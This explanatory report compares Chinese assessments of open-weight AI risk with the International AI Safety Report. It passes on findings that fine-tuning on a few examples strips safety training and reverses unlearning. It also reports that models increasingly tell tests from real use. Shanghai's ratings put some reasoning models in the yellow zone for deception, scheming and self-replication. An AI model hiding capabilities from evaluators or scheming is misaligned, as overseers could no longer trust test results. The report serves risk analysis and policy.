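# Open-weight model risk in Chinese frontier AI assessments and the International AI Safety Report

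## What are open-weight models, and which assessments are compared?

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces in response to any input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on computers under its developer's control, and outsiders use it through a service such as a chat application or an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests.

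Chinese companies publish the weights of many of the most capable models that anyone can download. Chinese researchers and standards bodies have assessed the dangers of advanced AI, sometimes with particular attention to open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report), which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, also assesses these dangers. The Chinese assessments and the Report may reach conflicting conclusions, but they are such different kinds of documents that a difference between them does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about the danger.

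### Open weights and open source

The current edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise for AI safety and governance, uses the same definition. The glossary of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, has nearly the same wording.

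"Open source" is a stronger term than "open-weight". In software it usually means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code under a licence with few conditions. For a model, the equivalent would include the training code and training data, which most developers who publish weights do not release. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, whose weights can be downloaded but whose licence is restrictive, and for which Meta published only the code for running the models. They describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use, and treat the three most open levels as open-weight.

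Everyday usage is looser. In Chinese discussions of risk, "open source" mostly means what Bengio and colleagues would call open-weight. For example, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted the models it tested into "Open-Source" and "Proprietary", and put Llama in the "Open-Source" group.

Alibaba and DeepSeek have loosened the licences on their open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2024 Alibaba restricted two sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model to research use, and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3. A year later, both companies released more capable models under standard permissive licences that allow almost any use. Even a restrictive licence cannot stop someone who ignores it from running the model.

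### What a developer loses when the weights go out

Developers guard against harmful use in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which builds the safeguard into the weights. They also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters on prompts and answers, usage monitoring, and account bans.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran its Kimi K3 model as a service before publishing the weights, which it planned to release in full by 27 July 2026. Scientific American reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in mid-July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Any company that hosts a model can control who uses it in this way, whether or not capacity is the reason.

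If a subscriber asks a hosted model like K3 for working malware, the model may refuse. If it does not, a filter can block the answer. The company can also spot repeated attempts in its logs and close the account. If a way to bypass the refusals starts to circulate, the company can fix the copy that all its subscribers use.

Someone who receives a model's weights also gets its refusals, because training encodes them in the weights. The company's filters, logs and user accounts stay on its servers. If the company releases a corrected version, it reaches only those who choose to install it. The company also cannot take the weights back, a point that Bengio and colleagues treat as central. It still runs its own service, and it made all the choices before release, including what to train on and whether to publish the weights at all.

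Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can also remove the model's refusals by undoing earlier training. People mostly use it for harmless purposes, such as teaching a model legal drafting or a minority language. But Tse and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, write that a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the refusals by accident. Keeping hazardous material out of the original training data is the safeguard that best survives fine-tuning, because the model has no hidden skill to recover, although a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

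Two things complicate this contrast. First, few people have the hardware to run the largest open models, let alone retrain them. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) puts one such model, K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they add that one capable team can strip the safeguards and post the result, which people without that skill can then download. Second, some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service (Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5), and customers can use it to override a hosted model's refusals, though the host can see this happening and cut the customer off.

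An open-weight model can be tested in two ways. An as-released test examines the model with its original safeguards. A modified-model test examines it after someone has weakened or removed its refusals, to find out what a malicious user could get from it. The same model can look low-risk in one test and alarming in the other. Tse and colleagues argue that only worst-case testing is adequate for open-weight models, because the developer can't control which version people run.

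Ordinary defects also spread when companies build products on a downloaded model. Each product inherits the model's flaws, so if thousands of companies build on the same model, their products all have the same flaws. This is called defect propagation, and it happens even when no one intends harm.

### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, made Chinese open-weight models famous in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Alibaba, a technology group with its own cloud business, publishes the Qwen family in many sizes. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, which are strongest at coding and using software tools. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including these four.

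By summer 2026, the openly distributed Chinese models included DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. Within a day of its launch, K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a program that users see). The Wire China calls this a first for a Chinese model. The leaderboard covers only one kind of programming, so K3's rank is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

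How many people use these models is harder to say. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own machines without telling anybody, so researchers fall back on counts from hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models. The figures that Meinhardt and colleagues collected stop in autumn 2025:

- Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers.
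- In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site.
- In the same month, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on the site had a Chinese model as their base.

The number of derivatives is the most informative of these counts about risk, because each derivative shows that somebody has already modified the model and passed it on, whereas a downloaded model may sit unused. None of the counts reflects the 2026 releases. The evidence for this year is mostly judgements, such as that of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who describes open models as "overwhelmingly dominated by Chinese AI companies" (Chan, in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI*).

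### The documents

The Report first appeared in January 2025. Two shorter Key Updates followed in late 2025, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. A writing team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific literature on general-purpose AI. The team has full discretion over the content and makes no specific policy recommendations.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of procedures for developers that defines "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (intolerable outcomes). The laboratory then tested models against those lines. Its 2025 technical report on these tests covers 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, in seven areas of risk. Version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), updates the assessment in five of those areas.

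Concordia AI also works independently. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers a monitoring platform that scores models for risk and the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which survey the country's policy and research. Its newest publication is the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, a companion to the Shanghai framework.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* each September since 2024. The first version was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The second version categorized risks in more detail and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework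 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that the second version is not binding, but they read it as a sign of official thinking because TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

| Document | Author and dates | Legal status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Bengio and colleagues; January 2025, February 2026 (Key Updates in late 2025) | None | Synthesise published research for policymakers |
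| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI; 2025, July 2026 | Voluntary | Give developers thresholds and procedures |
| Technical reports on that framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory; July 2025, February 2026 | None | Test models against the thresholds |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI; version 2.0 in July 2026 | None | Score models for risk over time |
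| *State of AI Safety in China* | Concordia AI; latest edition July 2026 | None | Survey Chinese policy and research |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Tse and colleagues; November 2026 | Voluntary | Adapt the Shanghai framework to open weights |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework* | TC260; September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance, not binding | List risks and countermeasures |

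These assessments are not directly comparable. Bengio and colleagues ran no tests of their own for the International AI Safety Report, so it can be no more reliable than the studies it draws on. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI run tests, and their results depend on which models and questions they chose. TC260 identifies risks and sets out who should do what about them, but does not measure anything.

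The 2026 edition of the Report came out five months before Kimi K3 and discusses open-weight models from 2025. A gloomier tone in a Chinese document from September 2026 may therefore reflect the models of that summer more than a different philosophy.

### Who wrote them

The International AI Safety Report has some ties to the Chinese assessments. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belongs to its writing group, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among its senior advisers. China was also among the countries that nominated members to its Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback.

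People who worked on the Report have also contributed to, commented on or analysed the Chinese documents. Tse and colleagues thank Ng and Stephen Casper of MIT, who is also in the Report's writing group, for comments on their framework. Zhang and Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead of the Report, contributed to the World Internet Conference's study. Scott Singer, another of the Report's writers, analysed the TC260 framework with Matt Sheehan.

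The links are even closer on the Chinese side. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses to test models, and wrote its own open-weight framework with a company that releases open-weight models. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between teams without such ties. The Report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its advisers or of the states that supported it. China nominated a panel member, but that does not mean it endorses what Bengio and colleagues wrote about open weights.

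### Three ways to differ

Assessments can differ in their findings. For example, two teams might run the same kind of test on the same model to see whether it helps with cyberattacks, and only one might conclude that it is dangerous. At least one team has then made a mistake or had an unlucky sample, and more testing should resolve the disagreement.

Assessments can also differ in what they measure. If one team tests a model as released and another tests a modified version, their results may differ widely and both be correct. Assessments may also cover different risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for biological and chemical risks in 2025, but the five areas in the 2026 update do not include them, and this omission is not evidence of lower biological risk.

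The assessments also differ in what they recommend. Two people can accept every number in a report and still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights, because one puts more value on cheap access for poorer countries or has more trust in society's defences. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The International AI Safety Report does not make policy recommendations, though it comes close when it states that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks. This limit is part of the Report's mandate, so the lack of a policy where TC260 offers one does not indicate disagreement.

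## What does the International AI Safety Report say about open weights?

Open-weight models have their own six-page section in the Report and also appear in the sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and risk management. Bengio and colleagues first describe the benefits of openness, then what developers give up when they publish weights. They end with the unresolved question of how to tell whether a particular release adds too much risk.

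### Benefits, on one condition

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most universities, small companies and poorer countries cannot pay that, but they can download a model someone else trained and adapt it to their needs. People who run a model on their own machines also keep control of sensitive data. Openness also lets more people look for a model's flaws, which makes it more likely that somebody finds them.

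Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing the weights if a model is too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this passage when they list the benefits of openness, but they omit the condition that the model be too weak to be dangerous. Their own framework is about the most capable open-weight models, which are the least likely to meet that condition.

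### Safeguards and monitoring

An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and can also study the model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share, without a hosting company monitoring the attempts. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, so the International AI Safety Report is mainly concerned with a determined minority.

The report's section on cyberattacks gives an example of misuse that an AI provider can disrupt. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and gets back code that helps it evade antivirus software. The provider can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account. Current models are too large to build into the malware, but attackers could avoid suspension by running an open-weight model on their own server, where no provider can see or stop them.

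Companies that host models also supply much of the evidence about misuse. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Developers have no such record of how people use downloaded weights, so company reports probably undercount the misuse of open-weight models.

Image generators provide the clearest evidence of actual harm. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

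The evidence on biological weapons concerns what models can do and includes no documented attack. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The safeguards included stronger filters on prompts and answers, but these run on the host's servers, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without them.

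Many specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, are already open. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. General-purpose models make these tools easier to use by letting people operate some of them with requests typed in plain language.

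### The shrinking capability lag

The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model. The International AI Safety Report puts it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, based on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines scores from 39 benchmarks. The report also cites DeepSeek's R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and Alibaba's Qwen, which in August 2025 was the highest-placed open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used leaderboard.

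The lag matters for safety because it shows roughly how long the filters around closed models can keep a skill out of reach. If open-weight models follow within a year, people could download models during 2026 that are as capable as the ones that prompted the extra biological safeguards of 2025. This inference is rough because a general benchmark score is a poor guide to laboratory skill, and a developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data.

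The estimate of "less than a year" is also out of date, because the Report only covers evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026, when Kimi K3 topped the frontend coding leaderboard, an open-weight developer had caught up on that task. The result doesn't show how large the lag is in other areas.

The International AI Safety Report notes elsewhere that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind the best existing systems than behind the best closed models on the market.

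### Marginal risk

Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as one way to judge a release. Marginal risk is how much the release raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is low for a model that gives instructions anyone can find with a search engine, even if they look alarming, but may be high for a model that guides a novice through a step that used to take years of laboratory practice. Some companies already use this measure to state how much risk they will accept.

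Marginal risk is hard to estimate. Researchers come closest with uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with only the internet. Laws and treaties restrict such studies of weapons, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. A more recent study found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with substitute tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

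Even a good uplift study of this kind does not measure what one more open-weight release would add, because the comparison group has only the internet. To measure that, the comparison group would also need access to the open-weight models that are already public. With that change, the study would still not show how often people would cause harm, which depends on who downloads the model, what materials they can get, and how well defenders have prepared.

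The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Almost two years later, Tse and colleagues still find that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. Developers and governments are being asked to judge open models by their marginal risk, which few studies have measured.

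### How small increases add up

The other difficulty is that small increases compound. Each release may look acceptable when the total risk does not.

If the yearly risk of some catastrophe starts at 1%, and each new open-weight release raises the current risk by 5%, then the yearly risk after *n* releases is 1% × 1.05ⁿ. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Releases | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
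|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.05 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.63% | 0.08 percentage points |
| 20 | 2.65% | 0.13 percentage points |

A developer that accepts any increase of up to 5% would approve all twenty releases, even though the yearly risk would more than double. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 10% at the starting level and about 24% at the final level. A fixed ceiling of 2% on yearly risk would stop the fifteenth release.

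The problem comes from defining marginal risk relative to "existing models", which include everything that developers released before, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The releases come from different companies, and each can truthfully say that its contribution was small. Unless someone tracks the cumulative risk from many releases, no one is responsible for it. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities should change the threshold for release.

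The example makes the growth in risk look more regular than it would be. Many releases add no risk because a better model is already available. Defences can also improve, and open-weight models can help, for example by finding software flaws for people to fix. Cumulative risk could therefore fall while models improve. The calculation shows only that a series of acceptable increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total.

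### Why irreversibility calls for more caution

If a company publishes a model's weights and later learns that the model helps people make a toxin, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which would deter many casual users. But anyone who saved a copy can keep using it and pass it on. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open-weight models, fits on a USB stick.

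This should affect how sure a company needs to be before it publishes a model's weights. Imagine two companies with similar models. Each believes there is a 1 in 50 chance that its tests missed a dangerous skill. The first hosts its model, discovers the skill after three months and blocks it, so the public is exposed for three months. The second publishes its weights, so the public is exposed for as long as the model is useful to an attacker. Because a missed skill does much more harm in the second case, the second company should have required a lower chance of error before release.

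A company that waits can still publish the weights later, as Tse and colleagues note, but it cannot recall them once they are published. People go without the benefits in the meantime, so waiting makes sense only if the company uses the time to learn something, for example through more testing or a staged release to gradually larger groups.

Tests are likely to miss things. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous skill may not show up before release. A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. Outside groups have reportedly beaten developers' own test results on cyber tasks by adding scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in stages. The developer of a hosted model can respond to such discoveries.

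Private weights are not perfectly safe either, because someone could steal them and strip the safeguards from a model more capable than any open one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### When equivalent weights are already public

A developer might reply that its release makes no difference if people can already download an equally capable model. Tse and colleagues accept in principle that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. Irreversibility also matters less in that case, because another developer has already released a comparable model and that release can't be undone.

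This is a good reply when someone who wants to cause harm could use the earlier model just as well. The earlier model must be downloadable, since a closed model with the same skills comes with filters and monitoring. It must be as good at the dangerous task after modification, which similar scores on general benchmarks do not establish. It must also be as easy to run, because far more people can run a model that needs one graphics card than one that needs a cluster of servers.

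The earlier model must also be public already. If a rival's plan to publish next month were enough, two companies could each justify their release by pointing to the other's plan.

Tse and colleagues recommend an approach that fits these conditions poorly. They propose the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed models, standardised tests for models that equal them, and lighter checks for models well below them. But an open-weight model that only equals the best closed one may be the first at its level that anyone can run without a host, so its release could add a lot of risk even though its capabilities are not new. The best existing open-weight model would be a better comparison for deciding how much testing a new open-weight model needs.

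The reply therefore holds for most releases, which follow models of similar ability, but not for the few that first make a dangerous capability downloadable. Those few account for most of the growth in cumulative risk.

### Testing modified models

Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models should use the established tests for closed models and add tests that account for tampering. They do not specify how much fine-tuning testers should attempt, or with what data and computing power.

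An ordinary test, in which someone sends prompts and reads the answers, shows only the minimum that a malicious user could get from a model. Tse and colleagues argue that simulated tampering gives a closer estimate of the maximum. An attacker with more money or skill than the testers might still do better. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so skipping simulated tampering is riskiest for the largest models.

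In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. It reported that versions it had adversarially fine-tuned did not reach its "High" capability threshold, which it defines as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Adversarial fine-tuning is the right kind of test for an open-weight model, but OpenAI was testing its own product against its own threshold, and the result is weak evidence about the more capable models of 2026.

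Outsiders could check such results if developers gave auditors full access before release, one of the available measures Bengio and colleagues list. They also caution that the risk may not be low just because testers find none, especially if the testers had little access or time.

### Technical countermeasures

Developers have two main ways to make the weights themselves safer. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject, or they can try to make the finished model resistant to tampering.

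The evidence for filtering is stronger. Bengio and colleagues write that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but they cite only one study for that figure. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched later, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact number.

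Tse and colleagues report that filtering caused no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that it may affect beneficial capabilities. Both can be right, because a model that has never read about dangerous viruses may be just as good at law but worse at helping a vaccine researcher.

Filtering training data well is difficult because the datasets are enormous and in many languages, filters make mistakes, and the same document can be harmful or useful depending on the context. Filtering also works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The Second Key Update says that it may prevent assistance with weapons development, but that offensive text is harder to eliminate.

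Filtering is especially difficult to use against cyberattacks, because attackers need much the same programming skills as ordinary developers and defenders. A company that filtered out those skills would ruin its model as a coding assistant. Filtering is therefore likely to reduce the risk of biological weapons more than the risk of hacking. This matters for Chinese open-weight models because some of them, like Kimi, are strongest at coding.

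Attempts to make models resist tampering have worked less well. Researchers have tried to train models so that dangerous skills are hard to restore, or so that altering the weights makes the model perform badly. In January 2025 these methods were at an early stage and made models less efficient, less stable or worse at harmless tasks. A related method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. By November 2025 researchers had shown that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the unlearning.

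Newer results are more discouraging. Tse and colleagues cite work that broke state-of-the-art unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. An attacker therefore does not need any hazardous material to recover the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights. Tse and colleagues add that tests of such defences can make them look more durable than they are.

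*Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring after release, and finds little research on safety tools made for open weights. Casper, Bengio and several other co-authors of the paper also worked on the Report, so the two documents are not independent on this point.

Other measures apply after release. Hosting sites can ban models modified for harmful purposes. Developers can hide an identifying pattern in the weights, and researchers can sometimes work out which base model a modified version came from. These two methods help investigators trace a model's origin, unless someone has modified it enough to defeat them, but they cannot stop anyone from using a copy.

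### Who is accountable?

The International AI Safety Report raises the question of who should answer for harmful modifications to open-weight models but does not resolve it. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second group removes its safeguards, a website hosts the modified version, and a stranger uses it to commit a crime. The stranger is guilty, but it is unclear whether any of the others should pay for the damage.

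Criminal, contract and tort law already applies to AI companies (tort law lets victims seek compensation for harm). But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design decision, and responsibility is spread across developers, businesses that build on the model, and users. Open weights make both problems worse, because the developer has no record of what happened after the download.

A country's rules on liability for modified models would affect what developers do before release. A company would have more financial reason to test modified versions if it could be liable for modifications it should have foreseen than if its liability ended once the model was downloaded. A broad rule could also discourage universities and small companies from publishing harmless models, since they could not take on the legal risk.

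### A "should" in a report without recommendations

The Report says it makes no specific policy recommendations, but this seems inconsistent with its statement that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before release to avoid catastrophic harm.

One defence is that the statement describes a means to an end. A doctor who says that patients should finish their antibiotics to avoid a relapse is mostly making a claim about what causes relapses. The statement is also addressed to developers and does not propose a law. It does not specify which test results should stop a release, or who should check them.

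But the International AI Safety Report still takes a side in the debate, mentioned earlier in the same section, about whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or get special exemptions, for example from reporting rules. Bengio and colleagues ask for additional tests as well as the usual ones, so they favour more testing, at least as good practice. They also place the burden on the developer to look for danger before release, while others might prefer to wait for evidence of harm.

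This is best read as a recommendation about procedure. Someone who wants nearly all weights published and someone who wants the most capable models kept closed could both accept it and still disagree about what to do with the test results.

### What changed between editions

The core of the argument has been stable since January 2025. Both full editions contain the same sentence saying that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Nearby, the 2025 edition calls removal from hosting sites a "sufficient" barrier to many casual malicious users, and the 2026 edition changes "sufficient" to "significant".

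The report's main examples of open-weight models have shifted from American to Chinese ones. The open-weight section of the 2025 edition relies heavily on Meta's Llama models. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models, and Llama is less prominent.

The 2026 open-weight section is also narrower in scope. In keeping with the Report's new focus on risks from the most capable AI, it leaves out the 2025 discussion of whether openness spreads economic power or concentrates it. The 2025 Report noted that a company can publish a model, let it become an industry standard, and then use the community's improvements in its own products for free.

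The Second Key Update, in November 2025, added the estimate that open-weight models lag by less than a year, the evidence on abuse images and the finding that unlearning is easy to reverse. It did not discuss marginal risk. The 2026 edition kept the lag estimate and gave more prominence to filtering, citing the tenfold figure.

The advice to policymakers changed the most. The challenges listed in 2025 were mostly things governments cannot do once weights are public, such as enforce watermarks or restrict fine-tuning. The 2025 report also called for evidence of marginal risk and said there was no single correct answer, because governments and institutions have different priorities. The corresponding passage in the 2026 report includes the warning about compounding and says developers should evaluate risks before release. Bengio and colleagues had little more evidence about marginal risk than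 the year before, but they were more cautious about relying on it.

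## What did Shanghai AI Laboratory find, and does the release of weights enter its risk ratings?

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory rated 18 models for severe risks and found that none crossed a red line. It rated open-weight and closed models on the same scale. Its method gives a reason to treat a public release as more dangerous, but explicit rules for doing so came only in November 2026, in the companion framework by Tse and colleagues.

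The laboratory is state-backed, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The laboratory published the framework and the first results around the time of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

### How a model gets its rating

The framework combines three factors (E-T-C). The deployment environment (E) is the setting a model runs in, including its users, the rules that apply and any oversight. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is the skill that makes the harm possible.

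Suppose a novice wants to break into a hospital's network with a model's help. The novice is the threat source, and the model's skill at exploiting software flaws is the enabling capability. The deployment environment could be a hosted service that logs every request or the novice's own computer. The model is equally skilled in both, but the novice is more likely to get caught using the hosted service.

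The laboratory uses this analysis to define a red line and a yellow line for each area of risk. The red line is the unacceptable outcome, and the yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. The idea of a warning threshold comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on keeping safety in step with capability. The paper proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line, and stricter testing and stronger safety procedures for those above it.

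The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones, and each zone has its own deployment instructions. A model gets a separate rating in each risk area, so it can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for persuasion.

### Where open release fits in

Publishing a model's weights changes its deployment environment as the framework defines it, because that environment includes oversight and nobody oversees the copies people run on their own computers. Publication also adds threat sources, since more people can access and modify the model. Tse and colleagues cite both effects as their reasons for wanting a lower threshold for open-weight models.

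The July 2025 ratings show no adjustment for the release of weights. The laboratory included both open-weight and closed models to compare them, but the headline results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* give one rating for each area of risk. The only group of models they single out is those trained to reason step by step, whether or not their weights are public.

The laboratory's zones prescribe how to deploy a model, so a rating that calls for controlled deployment ought to depend on whether anyone can control it. A single scale for open and closed models makes more sense when a test only measures skill. Two equally skilled models should then get the same score, and the effect of releasing the weights can be considered later, when somebody decides how to respond to the score.

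Tse and colleagues rewrote the instructions for open weights:

| Zone | The laboratory's instructions (2025) | Tse and colleagues' instructions for open weights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Publish the weights in full, provided that modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Release in stages or to selected users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish |
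| Red | Suspend development or deployment until the risk is lower | Suspend release; if the weights are already out, rely on hosting sites and others to limit the damage |

Even the laboratory's green zone assumes that the developer can monitor how people use the model. For models with public weights, Tse and colleagues suggest using whatever feedback reaches the developer instead of monitoring. They also suggest tracking modified versions on public sites and studying abuse of comparable closed services for hints about how people use downloaded models. They admit that these methods would miss most use.

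The general framework, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026, makes the same assumption. According to Tse and colleagues, many of its procedures depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

Their own threshold weighs E, T and C against a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, better cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA both raise R. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from E, T and C exceeds R. Their threshold has no units or numbers for any of these factors, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each. Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on every test score and still put the same model in different zones.

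It is also unclear whose resilience should count. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the "receiving society", but anyone in the world can download public weights. A model whose risks China or Britain could manage might still do serious harm in a country with weaker defences. Few capable models would pass a threshold based on the least prepared country's resilience, while one based on the resilience of the developer's home country would expose other countries to a risk they had no say in.

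One of their easier recommendations to apply is that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in how a model is released. Under this recommendation, a company that rated its model while hosting it would have to rate it again before publishing the weights.

### The results of July 2025

The laboratory tested models that were available by 10 July 2025. Its headline results were as follows:

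| Area of risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
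| Self-replication | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models. So a model could stay in the green zone for cyber offence while scoring worse on safety than its predecessors.

These tests cover misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. They leave out the framework's fourth category, accidents, which includes a model's misjudgement in a power grid. Tse and colleagues classify defect propagation and the loss of refusals during harmless fine-tuning as accidents. The laboratory's first round of tests therefore measured neither problem, although both are more pressing for open-weight models.

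The 13 open-weight models included two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The laboratory first measured their general abilities, and these scores show how close the Chinese models were to their closed competitors:

| Model | Access | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Multi-step tasks with tools (GAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
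| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open weights | 69.7 | 83.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open weights | 69.7 | 79.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen-3-32b | Open weights | 68.2 | 90.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | Open weights | 52.0 | 57.2 | 24.8 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Closed | 77.8 | 91.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 75.8 | 87.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Closed | 73.2 | 80.2 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 50.0 | 51.0 | 34.6 |

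The best Chinese models were close behind the leaders on science questions and level with most closed models at programming. On tasks that require using tools over many steps, only R1 came near the leaders. This matters for the risk tests because answering questions about hazardous biology mostly requires knowledge, while breaking into a server or self-copying requires a long series of actions.

The sample can't isolate the effect of releasing weights, because every closed model in it was American and every Chinese model had public weights. If the Chinese models had refused fewer harmful requests than the closed ones, the cause might have been how they were released, the developers' budgets for safety training, or the size of the models.

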